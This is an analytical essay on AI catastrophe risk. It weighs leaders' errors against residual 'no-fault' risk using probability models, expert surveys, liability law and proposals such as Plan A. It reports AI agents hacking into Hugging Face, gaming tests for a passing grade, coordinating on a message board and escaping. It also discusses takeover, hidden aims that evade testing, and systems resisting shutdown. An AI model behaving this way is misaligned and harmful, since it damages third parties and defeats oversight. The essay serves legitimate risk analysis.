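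Leaders' errors are usually the easiest to correct while there is still time. A board can overrule a chief executive, and a company can change its rules within weeks, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ending a race is harder, because rivals must agree to it. A hidden fault is harder still at first, because nobody knows what to change until someone finds it. Carelessness can return whenever a company appoints a new manager, but a fix for a hidden fault tends to last once engineers understand it. Engineers who know why the Comet broke up can design every later aircraft to avoid the same failure.

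### Why the share of catastrophes that follow errors doesn't settle it

To compare probabilities, let e be the chance that leaders make a grave error, a the chance of catastrophe if they do, and b the residual risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if they don't. The total risk is

ea + (1 − e)b

If leaders make a grave error 60 per cent of the time and half of those errors end in catastrophe, errors account for 30 percentage points of risk (0.6 × 0.5). If the risk of catastrophe without a grave error is 10 per cent, no-fault catastrophes add 4 points (0.4 × 0.1). The total risk is then 34 per cent, and 88 per cent of catastrophes follow an error. If every leader avoided grave errors, a risk of 10 per cent would remain.

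Now raise the residual risk to 40 per cent and leave everything else alone.

| | Residual risk of 10% | Residual risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 34% | 46% |
| Share of catastrophes that follow an error | 88% | 65% |
| Risk if nobody made a grave error | 10% | 40% |
| Reduction from ending all grave errors | 24 points | 6 points |

If the residual risk were 40 per cent, inquiries would still find a grave error behind about two thirds of all catastrophes. They would naturally recommend better leaders, even though perfectly careful leaders would make the world only slightly safer.

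This happens because careless leaders face the same dangers as careful ones, plus the dangers they create. Out of 100 possible futures, 60 contain a grave error, and 30 of those end in catastrophe. If careful leaders were in charge in the same 60 futures and the residual risk were 40 per cent, 24 would still end in catastrophe, so careful leadership would have prevented only six of the 30 catastrophes. At a residual risk of 10 per cent, it would have prevented 24.

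More generally, ending all grave errors lowers the risk by e(a − b). The share of catastrophes that follow errors measures how often somebody would be to blame. The replacement test depends instead on the gap between a and b, which could be small even if almost every catastrophe followed an error.

Historical records could also make the residual risk look too low, because leaders find it easier to be careful when conditions are easy. Suppose half of all futures have a long lead time and half have a short one. With a long lead time, leaders make a grave error 40 per cent of the time and the residual risk is 5 per cent. With a short one, the figures are 80 per cent and 35 per cent. Three quarters of the futures with careful leaders would then have a long lead time, so catastrophe would occur in only 12.5 per cent of the futures with careful leaders. But if all leaders became careful and nothing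 else changed, the risk would be 20 per cent.

### The case that errors are worse

One argument that errors are more dangerous is that they add risk to a problem that care might have solved. In the example with the disregarded report, a delay might have let engineers repair the system, giving the world its benefits without the disaster.

The argument assumes that a is larger than b, which is nearly always right. There are exceptions. For example, a company that bungles its largest training run may fall behind and leave a more careful rival with more time. But such mistakes are too unreliable to count on, and on average a grave error surely raises the risk.

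It is less certain that care could have solved the problem. Care probably could have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it might do little against a system that has learned to pass every known test.

Having more developers makes both kinds of catastrophe more likely, which is a reason to worry about a crowded field rather than about errors in particular. One grave mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance that someone makes one grows with the number of developers. The risk also grows when no developer makes a mistake. If ten careful companies each build a system with a 1 per cent residual risk, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is nearly 10 per cent.

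The danger from leaders' errors also looks much larger if those errors include governments' failure to prevent a race in which every company then behaves defensibly. It seems right to include that failure, provided careful governments would have had a realistic chance of preventing the race.

The claim that errors are worse because people could have avoided them is less convincing. That may be a good reason to feel angry, but a danger that people can easily remove is less threatening than one they cannot. The claim therefore needs evidence that leaders will keep making the same errors after someone has shown them how to stop. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it restarted its hacking tests too soon in July 2026 but detected the September escape quickly.

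### The case that no-fault catastrophes are worse

One argument for fearing no-fault catastrophes more is that replacing the leaders would not prevent them. Even a careful developer's plan may need many things to go right. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for plans that cover several paths to success, partly because they show which path depends on the fewest conditions. If a plan works only if eight independent conditions all hold, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is only 43 per cent, so a company could follow the plan faithfully and still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

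The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If each condition had a 99 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold 92 per cent of the time. The conditions might also hold or fail together, which would usually make success more likely than the calculated figure. And a failed plan doesn't have to end in catastrophe if the company notices in time and stops.

There are also ways to lower the risk without changing the leaders, though they may be slower than dismissing a reckless executive. Safety research could give careful people better tests, and a government could give them more time.

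A no-fault catastrophe might also go unnoticed for longer, because there is no wrongdoing to alert people. After the executive dismissed her report, the head of testing could have gone to the board, the regulator or a newspaper, and journalists and lawyers would have had reason to pursue her complaint. If all the tests come back clean, nobody has such a report to leak or any misconduct to complain about.

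But wrongdoing doesn't reliably alert people in time. At OpenAI, early sightings of the agents' message board never reached the leaders who needed to know. Careful people also look for trouble before there is a scandal, and obvious harm attracts attention whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The lack of wrongdoing is a serious disadvantage mainly when the harm is hidden or slow. For example, if a government's tax revenue shifts year by year from workers to machines, nobody may ever have to answer for it.

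The last argument is that the causes of a no-fault catastrophe persist. A company can replace a reckless chief executive, but if the danger came from the race, her successor will face it too. This is persuasive about races but less so about ignorance, because people can learn from a failure if they survive it. Pressure also makes careless behaviour persist, since shareholders who reward risk-taking may choose another risk-taker. And persistent causes are a special problem only after a near miss or a disaster that leaves people able to try again, since no later correction matters if the first catastrophe kills everyone.

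The case for fearing no-fault catastrophes more is therefore stronger on the claim that they are harder to correct than on the claim that they give less warning. It is strongest where a race leaves each company with no safe choice. But it doesn't show that such catastrophes are more likely. To judge that, we would need to know how much of the risk careful leaders could prevent.

### How hard the problem is

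In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes how hard it is to make AI safe from how competently people respond to the problem. On his account, the problem is harder when dangerous aims and failures of oversight appear more consistently, affect a wider range of AI systems, and take more effort and resources to resolve. A civilisation is more competent if it can avoid failure on a harder version of the problem. Competence includes good safety techniques, accurate estimates of risk, and enough restraint to stop before a system becomes too dangerous.

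Catastrophe can happen because people respond badly to a manageable problem, or because the problem is too hard even for a good response. This distinction is similar to the one between errors and no-fault catastrophes, but not the same, because a civilisation can be less competent than it needs to be without any leader making an error. For example, scientists may not yet have invented the test that would reveal a flaw.

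Some invented figures show how much depends on the difficulty.

| How hard the problem is | Risk with careless leaders | Risk with careful leaders | Reduction from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Moderately hard | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Extremely hard | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

Careful leadership makes the most difference when the problem is moderately hard, because even careless leaders will probably survive an easy problem and even careful ones will probably fail at an extremely hard one. If the three levels of difficulty are equally likely, about four fifths of the benefit of careful leadership comes from the moderately hard case, while more than four fifths of the risk that remains under careful leaders comes from the extremely hard case. Two people who agree about how careless today's leaders are could therefore still disagree about which kind of catastrophe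 to fear, because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

With luck, humanity could survive even if safety rules were full of gaps and some companies were badly run. AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers train them for particular tasks, so they may already have an ordinary understanding of what a supervisor wants. A little more training might then be enough to make systems of roughly human ability behave as intended. Companies that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have reason to penalise dishonesty and to have AI systems check one another's work. If safe systems came to outnumber unsafe ones, people could use them to study how AI models reason, find weaknesses in computer security, or demonstrate a danger so clearly that governments acted.

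This is a good argument against treating a, the chance of catastrophe after a grave error, as close to 100 per cent, but it has three weak points. AI systems might pass human ability too quickly for anyone to use the safer ones in this way. It might be hard to build highly able systems without ambitious aims of their own. And a few dangerous systems might do more damage than many safe ones could prevent. The events of July 2026 are some evidence against the most hopeful version of the argument, because OpenAI's agents pursued a passing grade by means that no supervisor wanted. However, those agents were working without their usual safeguards.

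Even imperfect precautions can help careful leaders who get lucky, because a weak check might catch a fault that happens to be easy to see. Assuming that only a miracle could help would be as poor a guide as assuming that everything will be fine.

Carlsmith notes that developers can differ in how capable a system they can build, how capable a system they can handle safely, and what they decide about development and release. The most dangerous developer may be one that can build systems much more capable than it can control. A careful leading company with excellent safety techniques doesn't make the world safe if a rival can build the same system without those techniques.

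### Risk and lead time

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, had earlier estimated the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, under plans that need different amounts of political will. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the risk at 7 per cent under the most cooperative plan and 75 per cent if almost nobody makes an effort.

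Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives people about ten years to invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years for safety work. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for this work. Under Plan D, a small team with limited computing power does the work inside a company that has little interest in it. Under Plan E, so little effort goes into safety that the priority is to persuade more people to care.

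If 75 per cent were the risk after a grave error and 7 per cent the residual risk, most catastrophes would follow errors as long as leaders made a grave error more than about 9 per cent of the time. Careful leadership would reduce the risk by up to 68 percentage points, and errors would look like the much greater danger.

But the people in Plan A have more time than those in Plan E, as well as being more careful. A company with a six-month lead cannot get ten years by being careful. If it spends two years testing a system, a rival will pass it long before it finishes. Comparing Plan A with Plan E therefore measures the combined effect of care and time. To isolate the effect of care, we would also need the risk for careless people with ten years and for careful people with a few months.

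Care and time are also hard to separate in practice, because care can buy time in negotiations between governments. Governments that took the danger seriously enough might negotiate the ten years; otherwise, companies would have only months. So 7 per cent is closer to the residual risk for the world's leaders acting together than for the head of one company. It is the better figure for judging presidents if they could have secured international cooperation. The risk under Plan C is more relevant to a chief executive whose government has refused to help.

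That risk may be very high. Safety researchers have planned what a responsible company should do if it leads its competitors by one to twelve months. They concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice. They assume that its leaders would make major sacrifices to reduce the danger, including slowing down for several months. But the company could not learn enough in that time to be confident its systems were safe, and it might have to go ahead at substantial risk because waiting also looked dangerous.

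The assumed leaders are responsible but not ideal. They lean towards continuing and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. A person who gave full weight to everyone else's losses might stop making more capable systems, move the whole company to safety research, and give the results to whoever overtook it. Few boards would allow this, and the new front-runner might ignore the research. Still, some of the danger in this case could come from the leaders' preferences, not only their circumstances.

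Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers a developer whose only objective is to minimise the risk of disasters on the scale of a takeover, even if this requires dangerous actions. It calls the result "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world". Even a developer with the right aims could therefore have only risky options. Whether it picked the least risky option would depend on forecasts about its rivals that it could not check.

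Which kind of catastrophe is the greater danger probably depends on lead time. With ten years and Greenblatt's estimate of 7 per cent, little risk would remain if leaders were careful, so carelessness would be the main danger. With only a few months, the risk that remains under careful leaders could exceed the risk that carelessness adds. If the risk were 50 per cent under careful leaders and 75 per cent under careless ones, careful leadership would remove 25 percentage points and leave 50. The figure of 50 per cent is only an illustration, because an outcome can be the most likely of several without being more likely than not.

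On present evidence, a short lead seems a better assumption than a long one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind *AI 2040*, argues that no default path to superintelligence is safe. If he is right, the larger danger for companies acting alone is the residual risk, though much of that risk may come from governments' failure to give them more time.

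### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Greenblatt's figures are one researcher's estimates. Saeri and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own. This procedure, called the Delphi method, aims to let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior.

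The experts considered 24 AI risks over five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

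Saeri and colleagues report a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics if nothing changed, and a range of 14 to 17 per cent for competitive dynamics and governance failure together. Both categories, as defined, can include leaders' error as well as defensible conduct. Competitive dynamics covers races that lead developers to release unsafe and error-prone systems, which includes careless releases. Governance failure covers rules that fail to keep pace with AI, whether because a government ignored good advice or because the technology changed faster than anyone could write sensible rules.

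The scenario with practical efforts is more useful because it resembles the replacement test. It replaces the conduct of companies and governments at the same time, and its precautions are cost-effective for society as a whole, which is roughly the standard of care in Learned Hand's formula. The experts thought such efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to about 7 per cent. On this reading, more than half of the danger from competition is avoidable.

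For some other risks, the chance of catastrophe fell by less than half. It fell from 21.5 to about 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking, and from 18 to about 11 per cent for concentration of power. In their comments, experts attributed much of the remaining risk to self-reinforcing advantages. For example, companies that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it and so to develop more.

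These results are evidence against a simple version of the claim that structural causes persist while errors are easy to correct. Competition is clearly a structural cause, yet the experts expected it to be among the risks that practical efforts would reduce most. This may be because those efforts included action by governments, which can restrain every company at once. It may also be because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a risk that starts higher has further to fall.

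Developers and governments could also fail together. The experts held these two groups most responsible for preventing harm, but a company in a race loses ground if it takes precautions alone, so it has a motive to press for weaker regulation. A race can therefore raise both the frequency of errors (e in the formula) and the residual risk (b). An inquiry would then find more people at fault, but replacing them would achieve less.

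### How far to trust the estimates

These numbers for Plan A and Plan E are estimates, unlike an airline's accident rate, which is calculated from counts of flights and crashes. There have been no AI takeovers, so we can't check Greenblatt's estimates against past cases to learn how well he judges the danger.

Averaging many experts' views removes some individual mistakes but not the ones they share. The survey's 95 per cent confidence interval for competitive dynamics, 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, describes the uncertainty in the experts' average answer, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and just 68 of the 272 listed competitive dynamics as an area of expertise. People who choose to study a danger and volunteer to answer questions about it may be more worried than their colleagues.

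People with a record of accurate forecasts tend to give lower probabilities for extreme events than specialists do. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent in such tournaments, but these used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, around 800 million deaths. Forecasters may be better at estimating probabilities and specialists may know more about AI, but neither group has seen the event it is predicting.

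The definition of catastrophe makes a large difference even within one survey. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers losing a year's pay of $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe, even though society might be flourishing otherwise. An economic loss like that is on a different scale from a takeover. The experts' 16.6 per cent and Greenblatt's 75 per cent therefore measure different events, and averaging them or subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

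The 24 risks also can't be added up, because many of them describe parts of the same event. For example, a race might lead a company to release a system with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use to attack a power grid. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. If those 18 were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 85 per cent or more, but Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the joint probability and caution against inferring it.

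The wording of the scenarios also matters, because the survey left each expert to decide what practical efforts would involve. One might have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. One participant objected to the idea of cost-effective efforts, arguing that people don't economise on safety in nuclear power. Another noticed that the estimates tended to fall by round numbers and wondered how much of the difference was due to habit.

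Greenblatt published his estimates in October 2025 and the survey ended the following month, both before the intrusion into Hugging Face. That incident is a reason to raise estimates of how likely grave errors are, because a leading company missed several chances to stop it. It is much weaker evidence about the residual risk, because careful people would probably have prevented it.

The estimates are good enough to conclude that leaders' conduct matters, but that even careful leaders would not make AI safe. Both sources expect the danger to fall a long way when people make an effort. However, Greenblatt still estimates a 7 per cent risk of takeover with ten years and strong cooperation, and the experts estimated at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks despite practical efforts. Both conclusions depend on the judgment of people who already take the danger seriously.

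Existing estimates are not good enough to show whether the risk remaining under careful leaders would be 10 per cent, meaning they would remove most of the danger, or 40 per cent, meaning they would barely reduce it. A survey could produce a better estimate by specifying the lead time, describing exactly what careful leaders would do, and asking the same people for the risk with and without such leaders.

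## Where effort to reduce risk should go

People deciding where to spend their money or careers don't know how large the residual risk is. They can still work out which remedies suit each kind of catastrophe and how much their choice depends on the size of that risk.

### Matching remedies to causes

The two companies in the opening example needed different help. At the first, legal protection for whistleblowers would have made it easier for the head of testing to take her dismissed report to the regulator. An outside auditor might have found the report without her, and a rule requiring two people to approve every release would have given someone else the chance to refuse.

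None of this would have helped the second company, whose tests had found nothing to report. It needed a different kind of test or the time to invent one. It could hardly have gained much time without an agreement with its rival. In both cases, the electricity companies could have limited the damage by keeping a way to run their grids by hand.

| Cause | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
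| A leader dismisses a warning | Protection for whistleblowers, a second person who can stop a release | Useless if nobody has noticed the danger |
| A developer misjudges its system | Outside audits | Auditors may have no test that reveals the fault |
| Thieves steal a model | Security rules | A rival can still build its own |
| People respond too slowly | Deadlines for reporting incidents | Some harm is irreversible before anyone sees it |
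| A race leaves no time for safety work | Verified agreements, a longer lead | People may waste the time |
| Nobody can detect a hidden aim | Better alignment methods | Careless companies may not use them |
| A fault escapes every check | Manual controls, backups, a way to shut systems down | A powerful system may resist |

The first four remedies mainly reduce error, and the last three mainly reduce residual risk. Some of them are already law. The EU requires companies that build the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and California requires frontier developers to report critical ones to a state agency, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?*. California doesn't publish its reports, which may encourage companies to be frank but prevents rivals from learning from them directly.

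An audit's value depends on how much the auditors are allowed to see. An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes preparing a report on the danger of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained its models. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

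An audit like that can catch a company breaking its own rules, but it is unlikely to find a danger nobody has thought of. The evaluator would prefer companies to open all their research to outsiders, who could run their own experiments. This might reveal unsuspected dangers and so reduce residual risk as well as error. But the companies would also lose most of their trade secrets, so the evaluator expects to have to settle for less.

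### What a small improvement is worth

The total risk of catastrophe is ea + (1 − e)b, where e is the chance of a grave error, a is the chance of catastrophe after one, and b is the residual risk, the chance of catastrophe without one. Cutting e by one percentage point lowers the total by a − b points, because one future in 100 moves from risk a to risk b. Cutting b by one point lowers the total by 1 − e points, because it helps only in futures without a grave error.

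If a is 50 per cent, the gains in percentage points are:

| Chance of grave error (e) | Residual risk (b) | Gain from cutting e by one point | Gain from cutting b by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

As leaders become more careful, it becomes more valuable to reduce the risk that remains even when they act defensibly, because more possible futures depend on that risk. The value of preventing another error stays the same.

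However, one point of residual risk may be much harder to remove than one point of error. Suppose instead that a given amount of work removes a tenth of whatever it is aimed at. When e is 60 per cent and b is 10 per cent, removing a tenth of the errors lowers the total risk by 2.4 points, while removing a tenth of the residual risk lowers it by 0.4. If b is 40 per cent, the figures are 0.6 and 1.6, so working on residual risk lowers the total more. The choice therefore depends heavily on the value of b, which nobody knows.

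The two kinds of work also affect each other. Suppose e is 60 per cent, a is 50 per cent and b is 20 per cent, for a total risk of 38 per cent. Halving the chance of error lowers the total by 9 points. What happens when structural work is added depends on whether it helps careless leaders too:

| | Structural work halves only b | Structural work halves a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from halving errors alone | 9 points | 9 points |
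| Gain from structural work alone | 4 points | 19 points |
| Sum of the separate gains | 13 points | 28 points |
| Gain from doing both | 16 points | 23.5 points |

If structural work lowers only b, the two kinds of work reinforce each other. A new test for hidden aims would fit this pattern if only careful companies ran it, because the test would then do more good if more companies were careful. If structural work lowers a and b in proportion, the two kinds of work partly replace each other. For example, keeping AI systems off electricity grids protects people whether or not companies are careful, so being careful reduces the remaining risk by less.

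An agreement to slow down would probably lower all three quantities, because people make fewer mistakes when they have more time. That is a strong reason to seek one if it has a reasonable chance of happening.

### Cost, tractability and neglect

Many ways of preventing errors take little effort. OpenAI, for example, only had to run its existing monitors on its hacking tests. The tools for checking compliance with an international agreement look affordable. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

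Political agreement is much harder to get than equipment. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of a deal like the one it proposes at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent even with a deal. Without one, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. If the risk without a deal is 50 per cent, a campaign that makes a deal one percentage point more likely lowers the total risk by 0.35 percentage points. If the risk without a deal is 20 per cent, the same campaign lowers it by 0.05 points. People who are less worried than Kokotajlo can therefore reasonably prefer to work on preventing errors.

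Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest parts. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, which experts had rated in an earlier survey by the same team. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. None of the 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, although the experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Of the 13 that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

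This shows that big companies say very little in public about AI races. It is weaker evidence that they do nothing about the dangers, since a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Of the 100 companies, 71 described some precaution, though they rarely said which risk it was for. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded, and Anthropic's safety policy discusses competition at length. The researchers collected the documents before the attack on Hugging Face, so companies may have more to say now.

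Saeri and colleagues want regulators to make companies report on a standard list of risks and say which risk each precaution addresses. They point out that after Britain required listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors. But a company can't end a race between AI developers by itself, as it can cut its own emissions, so disclosure would probably do more to prevent errors than to slow competition.

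Tentatively, companies should adopt the inexpensive protections against error at once, which would also leave fewer excuses for the next incident. Additional money and people would probably do more good if devoted to residual risk, especially if lead times are as short as they seem. Tools for verifying an agreement look particularly promising because governments could start developing them before they agree on anything else.

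### Making companies pay

Courts can give companies a reason to be careful, but the legal rule determines which kind of catastrophe they discourage. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that both rules encourage due care when only the person causing the harm can affect the risk. But only strict liability also encourages people to do less of a dangerous activity.

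Suppose a company earns $30 million from each AI system it releases, and each release does $50 million of expected harm to other people despite every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing, so it keeps releasing systems that do more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million on each one, so it would stop. It would still release a system that earned $80 million and did the same expected harm.

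Negligence rules discourage errors. Strict liability also discourages harm that occurs despite defensible conduct, so it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no court would have expected them to find.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. American law already puts blasting with explosives in this category and makes the people who do it strictly liable. But no company could pay damages greater than its resources, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil therefore proposed requiring companies to carry insurance and adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of something much worse.

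These damages could be enormous. Suppose a type of system has one chance in 100 of causing a modest accident, and one in 100,000 of doing $10 trillion of damage that its developer could not pay for. The expected unpaid damage is $100 million per system. To make the developer pay for that risk through modest accidents alone, courts would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each one.

American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation. Even then, it could face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

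Another objection is that strict liability could stop some releases that would have done more good than harm, because developers would pay for all the harm but cannot charge for all the benefits. It might also fail to slow a race, since a company that expects to win a vast prize may not worry about lawsuits, and foreign rivals may not face the same rule.

The most serious weakness is that courts can award the extra damages only if a smaller accident happens first. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, there would be no earlier accident to award damages for. Strict liability looks much more useful when agents break into other people's computers. Under strict liability, for example, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

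### Working inside the companies

Greenblatt has advised people who worry about AI takeover to work inside AI companies, because he thinks a company with little interest in safety may still let a small team work on it. A few people could then decide whether anyone monitors the most dangerous tests, or investigates a model that behaves strangely.

Having careful people work inside AI companies mainly addresses leaders' errors, though safety research there can also lower residual risk. This approach assumes that leaders who are not especially careful will tolerate colleagues who are, and sometimes listen to them. It can fail, as it did at OpenAI in 2026, when early warnings never reached the people who restarted the tests. Careful employees need the authority to stop a test, or at least a protected way to warn someone who has it.

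A talented engineer who joins an AI company to work on safety may also do harm, by helping the company build more powerful systems sooner or by making it look more responsible than it is. Those are good reasons to be choosy about jobs, but if every careful person refused to join, the companies would have nobody to notice the next warning.

People can work inside a company and also support an international deal. According to Mowshowitz's survey of opinion, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt called the AI Futures Project's proposal unlikely but worth pushing for, and thought even a partial version would help.

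### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

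Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

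The evaluators would mainly reduce error. The agreements would reduce residual risk by giving careful companies more time, and Amodei thinks even a year or two could make a great difference. He assumes that the heads of AI companies are willing to be careful but would lose too much by doing so alone. As the chief executive of one of these companies, he has an interest in believing this, so it is sensible that his first step would let outsiders check.

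Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for that charge, because he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Doing so would lengthen the American lead but make China less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together.

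Slowing AI development helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of slowing down, asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Mythos, a later Anthropic model, safe. He noted that safety methods had improved along with the models. This is a good argument against stopping too early, since researchers may need capable systems to study. It is a weaker argument against slowing down now, because today's models have already shown dangerous behaviour that researchers don't fully understand.

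Amodei and his critics also disagree about how large the residual risk is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei's view is a theory of safety through "operational excellence", which Amodei asserts more than he argues for. Mowshowitz accepts that mistakes could make the danger much worse, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

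Amodei expects b in the formula to be small once companies are careful and have a little more time, in which case evaluators and a modest slowdown would remove most of the danger. Mowshowitz expects b to stay large, which would mean that even companies that met Anthropic's standards would need a much longer delay.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The American-Chinese deal in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence by ten years. The AI Futures Project calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of".

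Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who helped with the scenario, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could enforce such a deal. They would first take joint control of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a handful of companies design or make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from each country could check what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

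Companies would publish their research and keep building better systems, up to a limit that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using them to study alignment. People would keep these systems in guarded data centres and not rely on the systems' good intentions. The team calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

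This plan mainly addresses residual risk. In its scenario, the American government makes only good choices, which is a strong assumption, while every other government follows its own interests. The scenario is therefore close to a replacement test for one country, applied to the future. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent risk even under the plan, which suggests that careful leaders with an extra decade could still fail.

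Some critics think Plan A is too rigid. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argued that it leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan leaves more room for it. Trial and error is usually a good way to make technology safe, but it works only if people survive the errors, and the plan's slower pace is meant to give them more chances to correct mistakes.

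Others object that controls on computing power would give governments too much control over people. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, points out that if nearly all business depends on AI, inspectors who can read what the systems process can read almost everything. One of the plan's authors replied that the controls could work with stronger privacy rules, and that a race would concentrate power even more. The reply is reasonable, but a government that had the inspection equipment might later drop the rules.

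### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson objects that the plan could make a later failure much worse. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he notes that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal held back software. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems could improve themselves much faster than if nobody had paused. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes this process about five times as fast. That would make it 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, so a transition that would once have taken a year might take a day.

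Whether this is a good gamble depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent if the deal holds and 80 per cent if it collapses. If the risk without any deal is 50 per cent, signing lowers it if the deal has at least a 46 per cent chance of holding. If the risk without a deal is 20 per cent, the deal needs a 92 per cent chance of holding. Davidson makes the same point without figures, saying that the extra speed matters far less to someone who already expects disaster than to someone who doesn't.

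To deter cheating, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. If American companies secretly broke the deal, China would destroy American data centres, and the United States could do the same in return. Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out these attacks. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, to stop a danger that many of their advisers might dispute. A careful person might well hesitate, and a delay of even a few days could be fatal.

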